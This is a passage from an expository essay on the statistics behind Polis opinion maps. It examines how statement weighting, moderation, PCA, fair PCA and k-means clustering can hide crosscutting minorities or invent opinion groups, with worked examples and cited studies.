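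Real minority statements usually have some support, so they lose less priority. In the town, a third of residents want the exemption and two thirds want night buses. After 30 votes on each statement in those proportions, the night bus statement would have 3.6 times the priority of the exemption statement if both had the same extremity. Raising extremity, *E*, from 0 to 1 multiplies a statement's priority by four, which would more than close that gap. Extremity therefore helps a bloc minority, whose statements line up with the main division. A crosscutting minority has supporters on both sides, so its statements tend to have low extremity as well as low agreement. They are then shown less often, which keeps the variance of their columns small and makes it harder for them to influence the axes.

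Wording can reverse the effect. Two thirds of the town would agree with "No driver should be exempt", and it would receive the higher priority, although it addresses the same question. If somebody had written that version, the matrix would record the minority's view as disagreement.

Passes lower a statement's priority even faster. A statement that three people pass on has 1/256 of the priority of one that three people support. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Comment Routing*, many passes suggest that a statement is unclear or irrelevant, but there is "active discussion" about whether people also pass on expert opinions because of their technical language. People could also pass on a precise proposal about disabled drivers' permits because only permit holders understand it.

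Some such weighting makes practical sense because the median participant casts 28 votes in a first session, and a purely random order would spend many of them on nonsense or near-duplicates. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *Semi Randomly*, any accepted statement can still reach any participant. According to an account on Polis's project site, the designers also chose not to subtract downvotes from upvotes, because the total conceals disagreement and they wanted to preserve minority opinions. Even without subtraction, the priority formula makes an unpopular statement hard to find. Other researchers, such as Halpern, Kehne and colleagues in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*, choose questions with the goal of fair representation.

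Polis hasn't always used these weights. Until January 2018 every available statement had the same chance of appearing, so the weights played no part in the Uber consultation. From March 2025 to July 2026 a bug made the chances equal again, so for those sixteen months the assumption behind the square-root correction was closer to the truth. Gelauff suggests using the bug as a natural experiment to measure how the weights affect results, but he hasn't carried it out, so the effect of the formula's 121-to-1 ratio on any published map is still unknown.

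Even when a fair lottery chooses which statements participants see, early participants miss later statements unless they return, and statements from the first days collect more votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Closing Commenting Early* describes reducing these gaps by closing submissions halfway through, for example after the first week of two. This fills more of the vote matrix, but anyone who thinks of a new point in the second week can't submit it.

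### Who decides what the columns are

Each statement's column starts with its author's vote, which Polis records as agreement without asking. Gelauff tested this assumption by predicting authors' opinions of their own statements from their earlier votes and from how other participants' votes on those earlier statements correlated with their votes on the new one. He could make predictions for 6,980 of 14,105 participant-written statements, and he predicted that the author would disagree with 18.5 per cent of these.

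Some people may well submit views they don't hold, to see how others react. But the prediction relies on people having the usual combinations of opinions, so it could be wrong about someone like Els, who opposes the car-free centre but wants the exemption. The 18.5 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of how many recorded agreements are false, though it does give Polis a reason to ask authors how they vote.

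Conveners write the first statements in a conversation. In the median conversation, these opening statements made up 17.6 per cent of the final list, and the highest share was 77 per cent. They also divide people more than participants' statements do, with disagreements making up 29 per cent of votes, compared with 17 per cent. Because PCA bases its axes on where votes vary most, and opening statements have the longest time to collect votes, they probably influence the axes more than their number suggests. Conveners can also choose to show them first. If they do, someone who leaves after seven votes may be placed on the map based only on the convener's statements.

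Participants' statements go through moderation. Under strict moderation, which 59 of 115 conversations used, nobody sees a statement until the convener approves it. In the others, statements appear at once and the convener can remove them later. In the 112 conversations that Gelauff could classify by length, conveners rejected about 45 per cent of the statements participants submitted, and fewer than half of all submissions reached another participant. Polis doesn't tell participants what happened to the statements they submitted.

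Conveners don't seem to reject statements mainly because they are unpopular. Gelauff compared 1,212 rejected statements that had at least ten votes with others in the same conversations that had the same number of votes. The rejected statements drew 9.3 percentage points less agreement, mostly because more people passed, and the rise in disagreement was too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with conveners removing unclear or irrelevant statements. The comparison excludes the many statements that conveners rejected before anyone could vote, and votes can't reveal bias in those rejections.

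Small and colleagues note that people submit more duplicates as the list grows, so letting everything through would create a different distortion. Suppose the six original residents also vote on two rewordings of the exemption statement and answer both as they answered the original. Three of the six columns now concern the exemption, so the first axis follows that issue instead of the closure. With two groups, k-means puts Dirk and Els in one and the remaining four residents in the other. Nobody has changed their mind, but the crosscutting minority now has its own group, and Els and Frank are no longer grouped together.

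## Which minorities disappear when opinions are reduced to two dimensions?

A minority's place on the map depends on how many statements concern it, as the two rewordings of the exemption showed. In a simplified case, this relationship is exact.

The axes that keep the most variance also leave the smallest total squared error when someone tries to reconstruct the votes from the map. Take a single statement on which a share *p* of participants votes −1 and everyone else votes +1. The average vote is 1 − 2*p*. Every vote squared is 1, so the variance is

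1 − (1 − 2*p*)² = 4*p*(1 − *p*)

This equals 1 for an even split, 0.84 for a 30/70 split, 0.36 for a 10/90 split and 0 if everyone agrees.

Now suppose that the same people dissent on *m* statements, always in step. An axis that gives these statements equal weights adds up *m* identical votes. PCA fixes the scale by making the squared weights sum to 1, so each weight is 1/√*m*, and a person's position is √*m* times their vote on one statement. Variance grows with the square of the position, which gives

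variance of the division = 4*p*(1 − *p*)*m*

If divisions of opinion are independent of each other, an axis that mixes two of them captures no more variance than the one with more variance does alone. PCA therefore takes the divisions in order of variance, and a two-dimensional map shows only the first two.

Among the six residents, the closure and the charges form a division with *p* = 1/3 and *m* = 2, so its variance is 1.78. The exemption's variance is 0.89, rising to 2.67 when two rewordings are added. The residents' divisions aren't quite independent, but the formula correctly predicts which one leads.

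### Three divisions and two axes

Suppose a larger conversation has 38 statements and three unrelated divisions.

| Division | Statements | 4*p*(1 − *p*) | Variance | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 66% |
| 30/70 | 8 | 0.84 | 6.72 | 22% |
| 10/90 | 10 | 0.36 | 3.6 | 12% |

Two axes keep 88 per cent of the variance, far more than the 28 per cent in the Uber consultation, but they leave out the third division entirely. Both axes give the minority's ten statements a weight of exactly zero, so the map places its members at the same points as people who disagree with them on all ten. The map has only four points, with 35, 35, 15 and 15 per cent of the participants, and one person in ten at each point belongs to the minority.

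In the full vote matrix, two people who differ only on the minority's ten statements are 6.3 apart (2√10), while two people who differ only on the eight statements of the 30/70 division are 5.7 apart. The map omits the larger distance because the minority has fewer people than the smaller side of the 30/70 division.

The 88 per cent figure also does not show how the loss is divided between the majority and the minority. If the minority votes −1, the average vote on its ten statements is 0.8. Each member of the majority is 0.2 from that average, giving a squared error of 0.4 over the ten statements. Each member of the minority is 1.8 away, giving a squared error of 32.4, which is 81 times as large.

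A bloc minority of the same size would still be visible in two dimensions. If the 20 statements of the main division had split people 10/90 instead of 50/50, its variance would have been 7.2, still the largest of the three, and the first axis would have separated that tenth of the participants from the rest.

### How many statements a minority needs

The crosscutting minority appears on the map once its variance exceeds 6.72. Eighteen statements give a variance of 6.48, and nineteen give 6.84. At nineteen, the second axis represents this minority instead of the group of 30 per cent, which disappears from the map even though nobody has changed their mind. The map again has four points, now holding 45, 45, 5 and 5 per cent of the participants.

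A minority of 20 per cent would need 11 statements to displace the same rival, one of 5 per cent would need 36, and one of 2 per cent would need 86. Halving a small group's size roughly doubles the number of statements it needs.

Few minorities will reach such numbers by accident. In Gelauff's data, only 15.8 per cent of participants submitted a statement. The median conversation had 332 participants, so a minority of one tenth would be 33 people, of whom about five would write something. If conveners rejected 45 per cent of submissions, as they did across the collection, these five would have to write seven statements each for nineteen to be accepted, whereas the participant at the 90th percentile wrote one.

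An organised group could deliberately influence the map by adding statements, and rewordings would work as well as new points. Conveners also add near-duplicates. Gelauff compared the statements that conveners added during a conversation with those of participants, and found that 9.8 per cent closely resembled a participant's earlier statement, while only 0.2 per cent resembled a later one. Some of these may be corrections. Conveners can't edit a statement, so they have to reject the original and submit a new version, and only one of the two then counts towards the map. Gelauff also reports that the groups can change "quite a bit" in early simulations that account for which statements derive from which.

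When a survey question had several ordered answers, Fowler and colleagues turned it into one yes–no item, because several items from the same question would be related by construction and could make public opinion look more structured than it is. They could decide this before analysing anything. A Polis convener faces a similar problem but has to judge, while people are voting, whether a new statement rewords an existing one or makes a distinction that matters to somebody.

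### Noise, overlap and missing votes

Real participants who share a view don't always vote identically. Suppose that one answer in ten, at random, is the opposite of what the person thinks. The shared variation in every division shrinks to 64 per cent, so the divisions stay in the same order and the two axes still leave out the minority. But the axes now keep only 54 per cent of the variance, and a reader can't tell from that figure how much of the rest comes from random mistakes and how much from the missing minority's views.

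Small divisions must also be distinguishable from chance. Completely random votes by 332 participants on 128 statements, the medians in Gelauff's collection, would produce a first axis with a variance of about 2.6, by a standard result on random matrices. The minority's 3.6 is not far above that.

A minority that overlaps with a larger division can reappear on the map, but in a misleading place. Suppose the entire minority belongs to one of the two main camps. The first axis then gives a little weight to the minority's ten statements. Ordinary members of the two camps are at 4.5 and −4.3 on this axis, and the minority is at −5.4. Its members look like the most committed part of their camp, but they vote exactly like the rest of it on the 20 statements that define the camps.

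Unequal voting matters most. If each participant votes on a random half of the minority's statements, and the software fills the gaps with averages, only a quarter of participants vote on both statements in any given pair. This reduces the variance of the division from 0.36*m* to 0.09(*m* + 1). If everyone still votes on the other statements, the minority needs 74 statements to appear on the map, instead of 19. People who raise an issue late in a conversation are likely to be in this position.

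### How many dimensions does political opinion have?

This matters because opinions in the United States don't seem to follow one or two dimensions. Broockman and Lauderdale cite research in which a single dimension explains about 30 per cent of the variation in the opinions people express. They also cite an analysis of repeated interviews with the same people, in which liberal–conservative ideology explained about 25 per cent of the variation that was stable over time. The second estimate is more informative because random answers don't persist from one interview to the next. Much of the other 75 per cent could be particular to individuals rather than shared by minorities, and a map can reasonably leave out individual differences.

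In another simulation, Broockman and Lauderdale tested how the one-dimensional model of Fowler and colleagues classifies people with mixed views. They created 5,000 people whose opinions in 15 policy areas were unrelated, 5,000 whose opinions followed a single ideology, and 5,000 in between. Exactly a third of the underlying opinions in every group were moderate. The model classified 75 per cent of the first group as ideological. It labelled 44 per cent of them moderates, compared with 18 per cent of the true ideologues.

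A second dimension recovers some of these people. When Fowler and colleagues added one, they found fewer respondents whose genuine views don't follow ideology, and they suggest that many such people combine liberal economic views with conservative social ones or something similar. Broockman and Lauderdale answer that the category would shrink in any case, because a plane can fit more patterns of response than a line. That is a good objection to counting types of voters this way, but the result is still useful for mapping opinions, since a plane that fits people better also misplaces them less.

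*Charting multidimensional ideological polarization across demographic groups in the United States* (Ojer, Cárcamo and colleagues, 2023) reduced 11,614 people's answers to 29 survey questions to just two dimensions. The answers were collected in five election years from 1992 to 2020. The direction that best separated people with and without college degrees was almost at right angles to the one that best separated Republicans from Democrats. The educational division therefore cut across party lines and was large enough to remain visible in two dimensions.

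To check that the map had lost no information, Ojer and colleagues used it to predict which party people supported. Accuracy was 76 per cent with all 29 answers and 75 per cent with only the two coordinates. This suggests that the map kept the information about party, but the test does not show whether it kept smaller divisions that cut across party. In the three-division example, the map predicts everyone's main camp perfectly even though it erases the distinctive views of a tenth of the participants.

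Political scientists often use *ideal-point models*, which place voters and politicians in a common space so that people tend to support the politicians nearest to them. Ramaciotti, Cassells and colleagues applied one to 1.8 million Twitter users who followed members of the United States Congress. Only distances matter in such a model, so rotating the whole space doesn't change how well it fits, and the data alone can't determine which direction is left–right.

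Ramaciotti and colleagues therefore looked for meaningful directions afterwards, using the words in people's profiles. The first dimension separated self-described Democrats from Republicans well. Attitudes to local and global concerns, and to liberal lifestyles, fitted other directions better. The researchers also point to countries where the left–right divide appears on the second dimension rather than the first.

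PCA fixes the rotation by ordering its axes by variance, but this order is unreliable when the variances are close. With nineteen statements, the minority's axis has a variance of 6.84, and the larger group's has 6.72. In a real sample, chance could easily turn the second axis into a mixture of the two, and a convener who named that axis would be naming something that few participants have in mind. People disappear when PCA discards the remaining axes, not when a finished map is rotated, because rotation keeps all the distances between people the same.

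PCA can also miss structure that involves three or more statements at once, because it uses only the relations between pairs of statements. For example, two towns of eight people might each vote on the same three statements. In the first town, each of the eight possible combinations of answers occurs once. In the second, only the four combinations with an even number of "disagree" votes occur, twice each. In both towns, each statement splits voters evenly and no two statements are correlated, so PCA has the same information about both. Yet no two people in the first town vote the same way on all three statements, while the second town consists of four pairs who do.

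Iannucci, Faqeeh and colleagues (2024), in *Multiway Alignment of Political Attitudes*, propose a measure that can detect such patterns. They set one issue aside, group people who agree on all the others, and measure how much a person's view on the omitted issue reveals about their group. They repeat this for each issue and average the results. In American election surveys, this alignment rises consistently over time, and party identification becomes more important. A map with few axes should therefore describe Americans better on average than it once did. That improvement does not extend to people whose views still cut across party lines. As their numbers fall, their views account for less of the variance, so the map is less likely to show them.

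### More axes and other kinds of PCA

A third axis would fully restore the minority in the example, but it is hard to know in advance that a third axis is worth keeping. A common rule is to add axes until they account for 80 per cent of the variance. Here two axes already account for 88 per cent, so following the rule would also discard the minority. Extra axes are also hard to show on a screen, since ten axes would need 45 separate two-axis maps. The three divisions also produce eight combinations of views, and Polis can report only five groups.

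Conversations may need more axes as they go on. Nishio (2024), in *2024-11-22 Cybozu Labs Study Session*, notes from a Japanese software laboratory, observes that groups on Polis maps tend to become less distinct over time. He suspects this happens because new statements add dimensions, not because the number of voters grows. His example of a bad case for PCA is a series of nested conflicts, in which A opposes B, both oppose C, and all three oppose D. Two axes can't fully show these three conflicts. When he applied PCA to 592 people's answers to 42 questions about the 2022 upper house election in Japan, the result was almost a single ellipse, though UMAP, a nonlinear method, showed clear clusters in the same answers.

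Grossi raises a different objection, that PCA isn't designed for binary data. PCA reconstructs each vote as a straight-line function of a person's position, so the reconstructed vote can be an impossible value such as 1.4. A logistic model, such as the one Fowler and colleagues used in one dimension, instead converts the position into a probability of agreeing, which stays between 0 and 1.

In two dimensions, a logistic model draws a line across the map for each statement, with likely supporters on one side and likely opponents on the other. This can let the map show most of a third division, because three lines can cut a plane into seven regions, enough for seven of the eight combinations of views in the example. If the rarest combination were the one left out, the model would misplace only 1.5 per cent of participants. The advantage shrinks with more divisions, because four lines make at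 most 11 regions for 16 combinations. Noisy or missing votes also make every line less certain.

Correspondence analysis, the method behind Ramaciotti and colleagues' map, handles tables of ones and zeros by comparing each entry with the value expected from the row and column totals. This gives rare choices more weight, which may help minorities, but it also makes the result depend on whether a statement or its negation is used, which PCA does not. If everyone agrees with about the same number of statements, one that 10 per cent support contributes nine times as much to the map as its negation, which 90 per cent support.

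### Fair PCA

Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues (2018), in *The Price of Fair PCA*, found that ordinary PCA reconstructed photographs of women's faces less accurately than men's, even when the sample had equal numbers of each. A group can make up half the data and still be represented poorly if it varies in ways that the shared axes don't capture. The most direct remedy is to change what PCA minimises.

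Their alternative, fair PCA, first finds the best axes for each group separately. It then chooses one shared set of axes to make the larger of the two groups' *excess* errors as small as possible. A group's excess error is how much its average error rises when the shared axes replace its own. Samadi and colleagues prove that the best solution always gives both groups the same excess.

Fair PCA compares groups by excess error because some groups are hard to summarise with any axes. Minimising the largest raw error could make the map worse for an easily summarised group without improving it for the harder one. The table shows the results of fair PCA on the three-division example, with the crosscutting minority as one group and everyone else as the other.

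| | Ordinary PCA | Fair PCA |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, minority | 32.4 | 11.8 |
| Excess over its own best axes | 25.7 | 5.1 |
| Average error, everyone else | 0.4 | 5.5 |
| Excess over their own best axes | 0 | 5.1 |
| Total variance kept | 88% | 80% |

The fair map keeps the first axis and replaces the second with a mixture of the minority division, which has about four fifths of the squared weight, and the 30/70 division, which has about one fifth. The map has eight points instead of four, so both smaller groups are visible. The minority's raw error is still twice that of other people. A convener would also have to explain a second axis that combines two unrelated subjects.

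The extra dimension in the title of Samadi and colleagues' paper comes from their algorithm, which first solves an easier version of the problem, in which axes can count fractionally, and then simplifies the answer. With two groups, the answer may need one more axis than requested, and each additional group may add another. The extra axes matter little if a computer will process the output. But if a screen has room for only two axes, a convener who wanted a guarantee would have to request one axis and accept a second if the algorithm needed it. The result would then be guaranteed only to match the fairest possible one-axis map.

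*Fair PCA, One Component at a Time* (2025) reduces some of these drawbacks. It adds axes one by one and equalises the loss between two groups at every step, so the loss is balanced even for a viewer who looks at only the first axis. In the paper's tests, this method took under three seconds on every dataset, while the original approach was slow on the larger ones.

*Fairness-Regularized Principal Component Analysis* (2026) makes the trade-off between total error and the worst-treated group's excess adjustable. It warns that protecting that group may substantially raise the total. It also proves that, under certain conditions, fair PCA is the same as ordinary PCA with some groups counted more heavily. In the example, the minority's weight would have to rise from 10 per cent to just under 20 per cent, at which point its division ties with the 30/70 one. Adopting the method is therefore a political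 choice, since the convener here would give some people's votes about twice their normal weight in drawing the map.

### Why fair PCA needs to know the groups

Fair PCA can't compute a group's error without a list of the group's members, and it doesn't protect a minority if the lists are of other groups. Suppose a convener runs it on the three-division example with the two main camps as the groups. Both camps contain the same proportion of the minority and the same mix of other views, so the same two axes are best for each. Neither camp has any excess error under ordinary PCA, so fair PCA returns the ordinary map. The minority is still missing, but the convener can now describe the map as fair. Grouping people by gender would give the same result if men and women had the same mix of views.

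Polis could get some labels from the *meta-statements* that Gelauff describes. These record facts about participants, such as "I currently own a cat", and the engine leaves them out when it draws the map. A convener in the town could ask who holds a disabled driver's permit and use the answers to define a group for fair PCA. This would help permit holders if they mostly share a view, but it would help Dirk and Els less if all they have in common is an opinion about the exemption.

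A convener could define a group by that opinion, but would have to choose that opinion from among all the others. A conversation with 128 statements offers at least 128 ways to divide people by their votes, even without combining statements, and protecting all these divisions would require far more than two axes. To choose a few, the convener must already know which minorities deserve attention, and finding that out was a large part of the map's purpose.

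KM and Jain (2026), in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA*, search the data for the division of people into two groups that gives the largest difference in average excess error, and then pass those groups to fair PCA. Checking every possible division is infeasible, so their main method starts from a random split and moves people one at a time to the other group whenever that widens the difference. On a dataset about university students, the group with the higher average excess error differed from the other mainly in course and institution features associated with social disadvantage, and to a lesser extent in gender.

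The idea suits a crosscutting minority, whose members have errors of 32.4 in the example, compared with 0.4 for everyone else. It would be hard to apply to Polis data, though, because KM and Jain require each group to have at least five times as many members as there are columns. With 128 statements, two groups would need at least 640 people each, or 1,280 in total, nearly four times as many as in the median conversation.

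Someone who votes carelessly can also have a large error, and the search could put such people in their own group. Broockman and Lauderdale argue that answers from a single occasion aren't enough to distinguish genuine unusual opinions from noise, and recommend asking the same people the same questions more than once. Polis normally shows each participant a statement only once.

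## When are opinion groups real, and when does the clustering create them?

K-means returns as many groups as the software requests, and *Rank-transformed subsampling* (2023) notes that it does so even when the population contains no groups. These groups can look convincing even when the data follow a simple bell curve.

### Cutting a bell curve in two

Suppose people's positions on a line follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Most people are near the middle, and their numbers fall smoothly on both sides. With k set to two, k-means cuts the curve at the middle and places each centre at the average position of its half. Chakraborty, Roychowdhury and Sifuentes (2018), in *High Precision Numerical Computation of Principal Points For Univariate Distributions*, give a formula for how far each centre lies from the middle. For this curve it is

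2 ∫₀^∞ *x* *f*(*x*) d*x* = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80

where *f*(*x*) is the height of the curve at *x*. Moving everyone to the nearer centre keeps 0.80², or 64 per cent, of the variance. A report could therefore say that two groups "explain" nearly two thirds of the differences between people, although the data have no gap. The cut even falls where people are most numerous. About one person in five is within a quarter of a standard deviation of it, much closer to neighbours on the other side than to the centre of their own group. The average silhouette of this split is about 0.55, compared with 0.74 for the six residents' line, which does have a gap.

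When k-means divides a two-dimensional map into two groups, the division depends on the shape of the cloud of points. If the cloud is round, every straight cut through the middle is equally good, as with the four residents at the corners of the square. If it is longer in one direction, k-means cuts across that direction, which is the first axis, so the groups match the axis automatically. Polis's two groups in the Uber consultation matched the first axis, but a single smooth cloud with the same spread along each axis as the real data would have produced the same match. Splitting that cloud into two groups would still have accounted for about half of the variance on the map. The map's division into two is therefore weak evidence that taxi drivers and Uber drivers formed separate camps, though they may well have done so.

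Statisticians have no agreed definition of a cluster. *Post-clustering difference testing* (Hivert, Agniel and colleagues, 2022) requires that members of a cluster resemble each other and that different clusters be separate. The two halves of a bell curve don't qualify because they aren't separate. *What are the true clusters?* (2015) is more permissive. It allows different "true" clusterings of the same population, but the analyst must argue for the properties that matter. Under that view, the halves of a bell curve are legitimate k-means clusters, and they would be a useful summary if readers understood them as "people below the middle" and "people above it". But readers of a Polis report are more likely to imagine two sides with few people in between, which is accurate only if the clusters are separate.

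### Why the silhouette tends to prefer few groups

Polis always looks for at least two groups, and the silhouette tends to favour small numbers of groups. Suppose a town has 80 residents who want the centre closed to cars, ten shopkeepers who oppose the closure, and ten disabled drivers who oppose it for different reasons. Members of the same group are on average 1 apart. Shopkeepers and disabled drivers are on average 2 apart, and both groups are on average 8 from the 80 residents who want the closure.

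With three groups, the silhouette score is 0.875 for the 80 residents and 0.5 for the other 20, an average of 0.80. Merging the two small groups raises their members' score to 0.81, because the nearest other group is now 8 away instead of 2. The overall average rises to 0.86, so the software reports two groups. It puts the shopkeepers and the disabled drivers together, although members of each group are twice as far from the other group as from one another.

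*When Does the Silhouette Score Work?* (Teng, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the score on simulated networks. The score often indicated too few clusters when one of three clusters held 80 per cent of the members, or when the clusters were weakly separated. In sparse networks it could indicate too many, because isolated members formed clusters of their own. Getting the number of clusters right did not guarantee the right membership. In one setting, the score gave the correct number in about 85 per cent of runs, but the match between the clusters and the true groups averaged only 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give.

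These were networks, not vote matrices, but *Establishing Validity for Distance Functions and Internal Clustering Validity Indices* (2025) also confirms a bias towards fewer clusters in other data. It reports that the silhouette always identified the true clusters in its own tests, where the clusters were well defined. The silhouette seems to work well when groups are obvious and similar in size, which is when a convener needs it least.

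### What recounting the groups can establish

When Gelauff recomputed the number of groups without the warm start, more than a third of the results changed. The table gives both sets of counts.

| Number of groups | Reported by Polis (114 conversations) | Recomputed (112 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 70 |
| 3 | 20 | 15 |
| 4 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |

The comparison shows that the number of groups depends partly on a technical choice unrelated to anyone's opinions, yet facilitators, journalists and researchers routinely present it as a finding about the public. The recomputed numbers aren't necessarily better, and neither count could have shown that a conversation had no groups.

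Group membership is even harder to verify. Gelauff tried to reproduce the groups and failed. He lacked the engine's earlier states and ran into several bugs in the code. The groups may still be correct, but they remain unconfirmed.

The number of groups is also a poor measure of division. Adams, White and Araujo (2022), in *Mathematical measures of societal polarisation*, describe a population with many clusters but 85 per cent of people in one of them, which is closer to consensus than to polarisation. Equally large clusters can also amount to a consensus if they overlap enough.

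A more direct measure suggests that Polis conversations are rarely split into two opposed camps. Faliszewski, Mertlová and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement, Diversity, and Polarization Indices for Approval Elections*, divide voters into the two most like-minded groups they can find and calculate how much this raises the average correlation between voters' choices. Two parties with exactly opposite votes score 1. Replacing 60 per cent of those votes with random ones lowers the score to 0.17. Completely random votes score 0.05 rather than 0, because some division always produces slightly more like-minded groups.

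Data from Polis scored lower than most of the other real elections in the study. This may be partly because the study counted only "agree" votes as approval, so disagreeing with a statement, passing on it and never seeing it were all treated the same. Missing votes weaken the correlations the measure relies on, so a conversation with two real camps could also score low.

### Why the groups seem to disagree so much

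Comparing the groups' votes on each statement is circular, because the software formed the groups to make those votes differ. Statisticians call this *double dipping*.

Suppose 332 people vote on 128 statements, the medians in Gelauff's collection, and everyone decides by tossing a coin. If an analyst compares two groups chosen in advance, about six statements will show a statistically significant difference at the 5 per cent level. If k-means instead forms the two groups from the PCA map of the same votes, about 45 will. The statement with the largest difference between those groups will typically have a test statistic, *z*, above 5, similar to the 5.14 in the town of 120 people, where the groups really did disagree about parking charges.

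Polis uses this statistic to choose each group's representative statements. Polis would produce two lists of distinctive opinions from the coin tosses, and a skilled writer could probably make a coherent ideology out of each. The difference in agreement rates would accurately describe these participants, but a convener could learn nothing from it about how other people's opinions fit together.

Hivert and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a single variable. They drew 200 values from one bell curve, split them into two groups with a clustering method, and compared the groups' averages with an ordinary t-test. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference, and in 2,000 repetitions the p-values were far too small.

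*Selective inference for k-means clustering* (Chen and Witten, 2022) shows that splitting the participants in half does not give a valid test of whether opinion groups differ. In this method, an analyst forms groups from one half, assigns each person in the other half to the nearest group, and tests for differences only in the second half. But the assignment uses the second half's own votes. People who happen to agree with a statement are more likely to be assigned to the group that favours it, so the groups differ even if there is no real division between them.

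Chen and Witten's own solution, *selective inference*, compares the observed difference only with differences in datasets from which k-means would have produced the same groups. In one of their examples, the centres of two groups are 4.37 apart. If the centres were closer than 3.59, k-means would have grouped the points differently. The test therefore measures how unusual 4.37 is among distances above 3.59 rather than among all possible distances, which is a much stricter standard. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* (2023) extends the method to one variable at a time, which is closer to comparing groups on a single statement.

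These methods assume normally distributed data, but a vote takes one of only three values. Chen and Witten's method also has to account for every step of the k-means run, including the starting centres. Polis's exports don't include those steps, so a convener would have to cluster the participants again to use the method, and would also have to account for the filled-in missing votes, the PCA and the choice of k.

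Holding back statements is simpler than holding back people. An analyst can form groups from the votes on half of the statements, then compare the groups' votes on the other half. If the votes were coin tosses, the groups would differ on the second half only by chance. If statements in one half reword statements in the other, the analyst is in effect testing the groups on the votes that created them.

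### Tests for a gap

A check can avoid circularity and still not show that a gap exists. The table compares the checks on three kinds of population. In the middle population, people hold real opinions that vary smoothly along a single scale. The entries assume plenty of data and few missing votes.

| Check | Coin tosses | One smooth scale | Two separate camps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silhouette, starting at two groups | Groups | Groups | Groups |
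| Ordinary test on the same votes | Groups differ | Groups differ | Groups differ |
| Selective inference | No difference | Groups differ | Groups differ |
| Held-out statements | No difference | Groups differ | Groups differ |
| Repeating the analysis on new samples | Groups change | Groups mostly stay the same | Groups stay the same |
| Gap statistic or dip test | One group | One group | Two groups |

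Testing groups on held-out statements doesn't reveal whether there is a gap between them, because opinions on a smooth scale are still related to each other. If a held-out statement has a correlation of 0.4 with people's positions on the scale, about two thirds of one group and one third of the other will support it. Group membership therefore helps predict people's opinions even though the line between the groups is arbitrary.

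Stability can mislead in the same way. If an analyst draws two independent samples of 332 people from the same bell curve and finds the best cut in each, the two cuts will typically put about 96 per cent of the population in the same group. With larger samples the cuts will agree even more closely, although the population has no gap between groups. Resampling is therefore most useful for identifying the people near the boundary, whose group changes from one sample to the next.

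The *gap statistic* compares how much clustering improves the fit in the data with how much it would in a population that has no clusters, usually one spread evenly over the same range. Splitting an even spread in half removes 75 per cent of the squared distance from the centre, while splitting a bell curve removes only 64 per cent. For data shaped like a bell curve, the gap statistic therefore selects one group, which the silhouette cannot do.

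The *dip test* checks whether a distribution has more than one hump by measuring how far it is from the closest distribution with a single hump. It cannot be used on votes on one statement, because agreement and disagreement always form two separate piles, so an analyst has to apply it to positions on an axis or to the distances between people. *An Effective and Efficient Approach for Clusterability Evaluation* (2016) applies it to distances and uses the result to decide whether to cluster the data.

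*Rank-transformed subsampling* describes a way to split the sample that avoids circularity. The analyst clusters half of the people to find the direction that best separates the groups, then tests whether the distribution of the other half along that direction has more than one peak. This works where the earlier split failed because the analyst never uses the second half's votes to assign them to groups.

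Opinions can form a single hump even when there are separate camps. An even mixture of two bell curves with the same spread has two humps only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Supporters of two parties could therefore have different average views and still form one hump, because their views overlap so much. A convener who knew each person's party could compare the two groups directly, but one who had only the votes would have no clear place to divide them.

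### Shapes made by missing votes

Tests for humps and gaps assume that the positions reflect opinions, but missing votes can also create structure. During Japan's 2024 lower house election, an online service called the "public opinion map" collected people's political views. The researcher who had used UMAP to find clear clusters in the 2022 upper house survey applied it to 3,970 people's answers to 84 questions.

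UMAP is designed to keep each person close on the map to the people whose answers are most similar. It can bend and stretch the rest of the space to do so, so it can show patterns that PCA's straight axes miss, but this also makes large distances on the map hard to interpret. In this case it produced about 13 small clusters around a central mass with no clear separation. The small clusters contained 655 people, and the other 84 per cent were in the mass.

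Almost all of the complex shapes inside the mass disappeared when the researcher raised the minimum number of answers per person from three to eight. The likely explanation, which he did not test thoroughly, is that he had filled the gaps with average answers, which made people who answered only a few questions almost identical to each other. UMAP works from each person's nearest neighbours, so it treated these people as a dense cluster.

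Polis's seven-vote minimum is useful because it excludes many such people. It doesn't solve the problem, though, since someone who votes on seven of 128 statements still has 95 per cent of their cells filled with averages.

The researcher suspected that the 2022 answers formed clearer clusters because politicians who answer under their own names follow party positions, whereas anonymous members of the public have no such reason to keep their opinions consistent. If he is right, a method that finds good clusters among politicians may find none among their voters.

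### Leaving people unassigned

K-means puts everyone in a group, whereas a *density-based* method such as DBSCAN, which the researcher used to count the clusters on his map, can leave some people out. The user sets a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. Anyone with enough neighbours within that radius belongs to a cluster, and so does everyone within the radius of that person. Clusters grow by linking people in chains, and anyone whom no chain reaches remains unassigned.

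With suitable settings, this method would treat a bell curve as one cluster with a few unassigned people at the edges, which is a better description than two opposing halves. It also avoids counting someone with unusual views as a typical member of the nearest group.

The clusters still depend on the settings. When the researcher increased the radius to leave fewer people unassigned, separate clusters merged. He also tried a related method, HDBSCAN, on 7,574 written arguments that a language model had converted into lists of numbers. It found 79 compact clusters, but they covered only 739 arguments and left 90 per cent unassigned. The clusters were useful for picking out recurring points, but a consultation that described only a tenth of its participants would be hard to defend.

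Dense groups are also difficult to find when there are many questions. If everyone answered 84 questions by tossing a coin, two people would disagree on 42 of them on average, and 95 per cent of pairs would disagree on between 33 and 51, so nearly everyone would be about the same distance from everyone else. Real opinions are more correlated than coin tosses, but a participant in a long conversation may still have no near neighbours. When the Japanese researcher clustered the original answers instead of positions on the UMAP map, he found that areas that looked dense on the map were not.

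### When groups are useful without a gap

Grouping can reveal unexpected combinations of views. A Polis-style analysis of one transport consultation found three groups, although the debate had seemed at first to be between drivers and supporters of public transport. One group wanted public transport, cycling and neighbourhoods where everything is within a ten-minute walk. Another depended on cars and was sceptical of public transport. The third, mostly rural, wanted better connections between towns but had little interest in walkable neighbourhoods.

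The account of this consultation doesn't include a test for gaps, but the finding doesn't depend on one. The clustering suggested which two ideas to compare, and anyone can check the result without the groups by counting how many people support money for public transport but not walkable neighbourhoods. If the number is large, policymakers have learned that ideas they considered a package appeal to different people.

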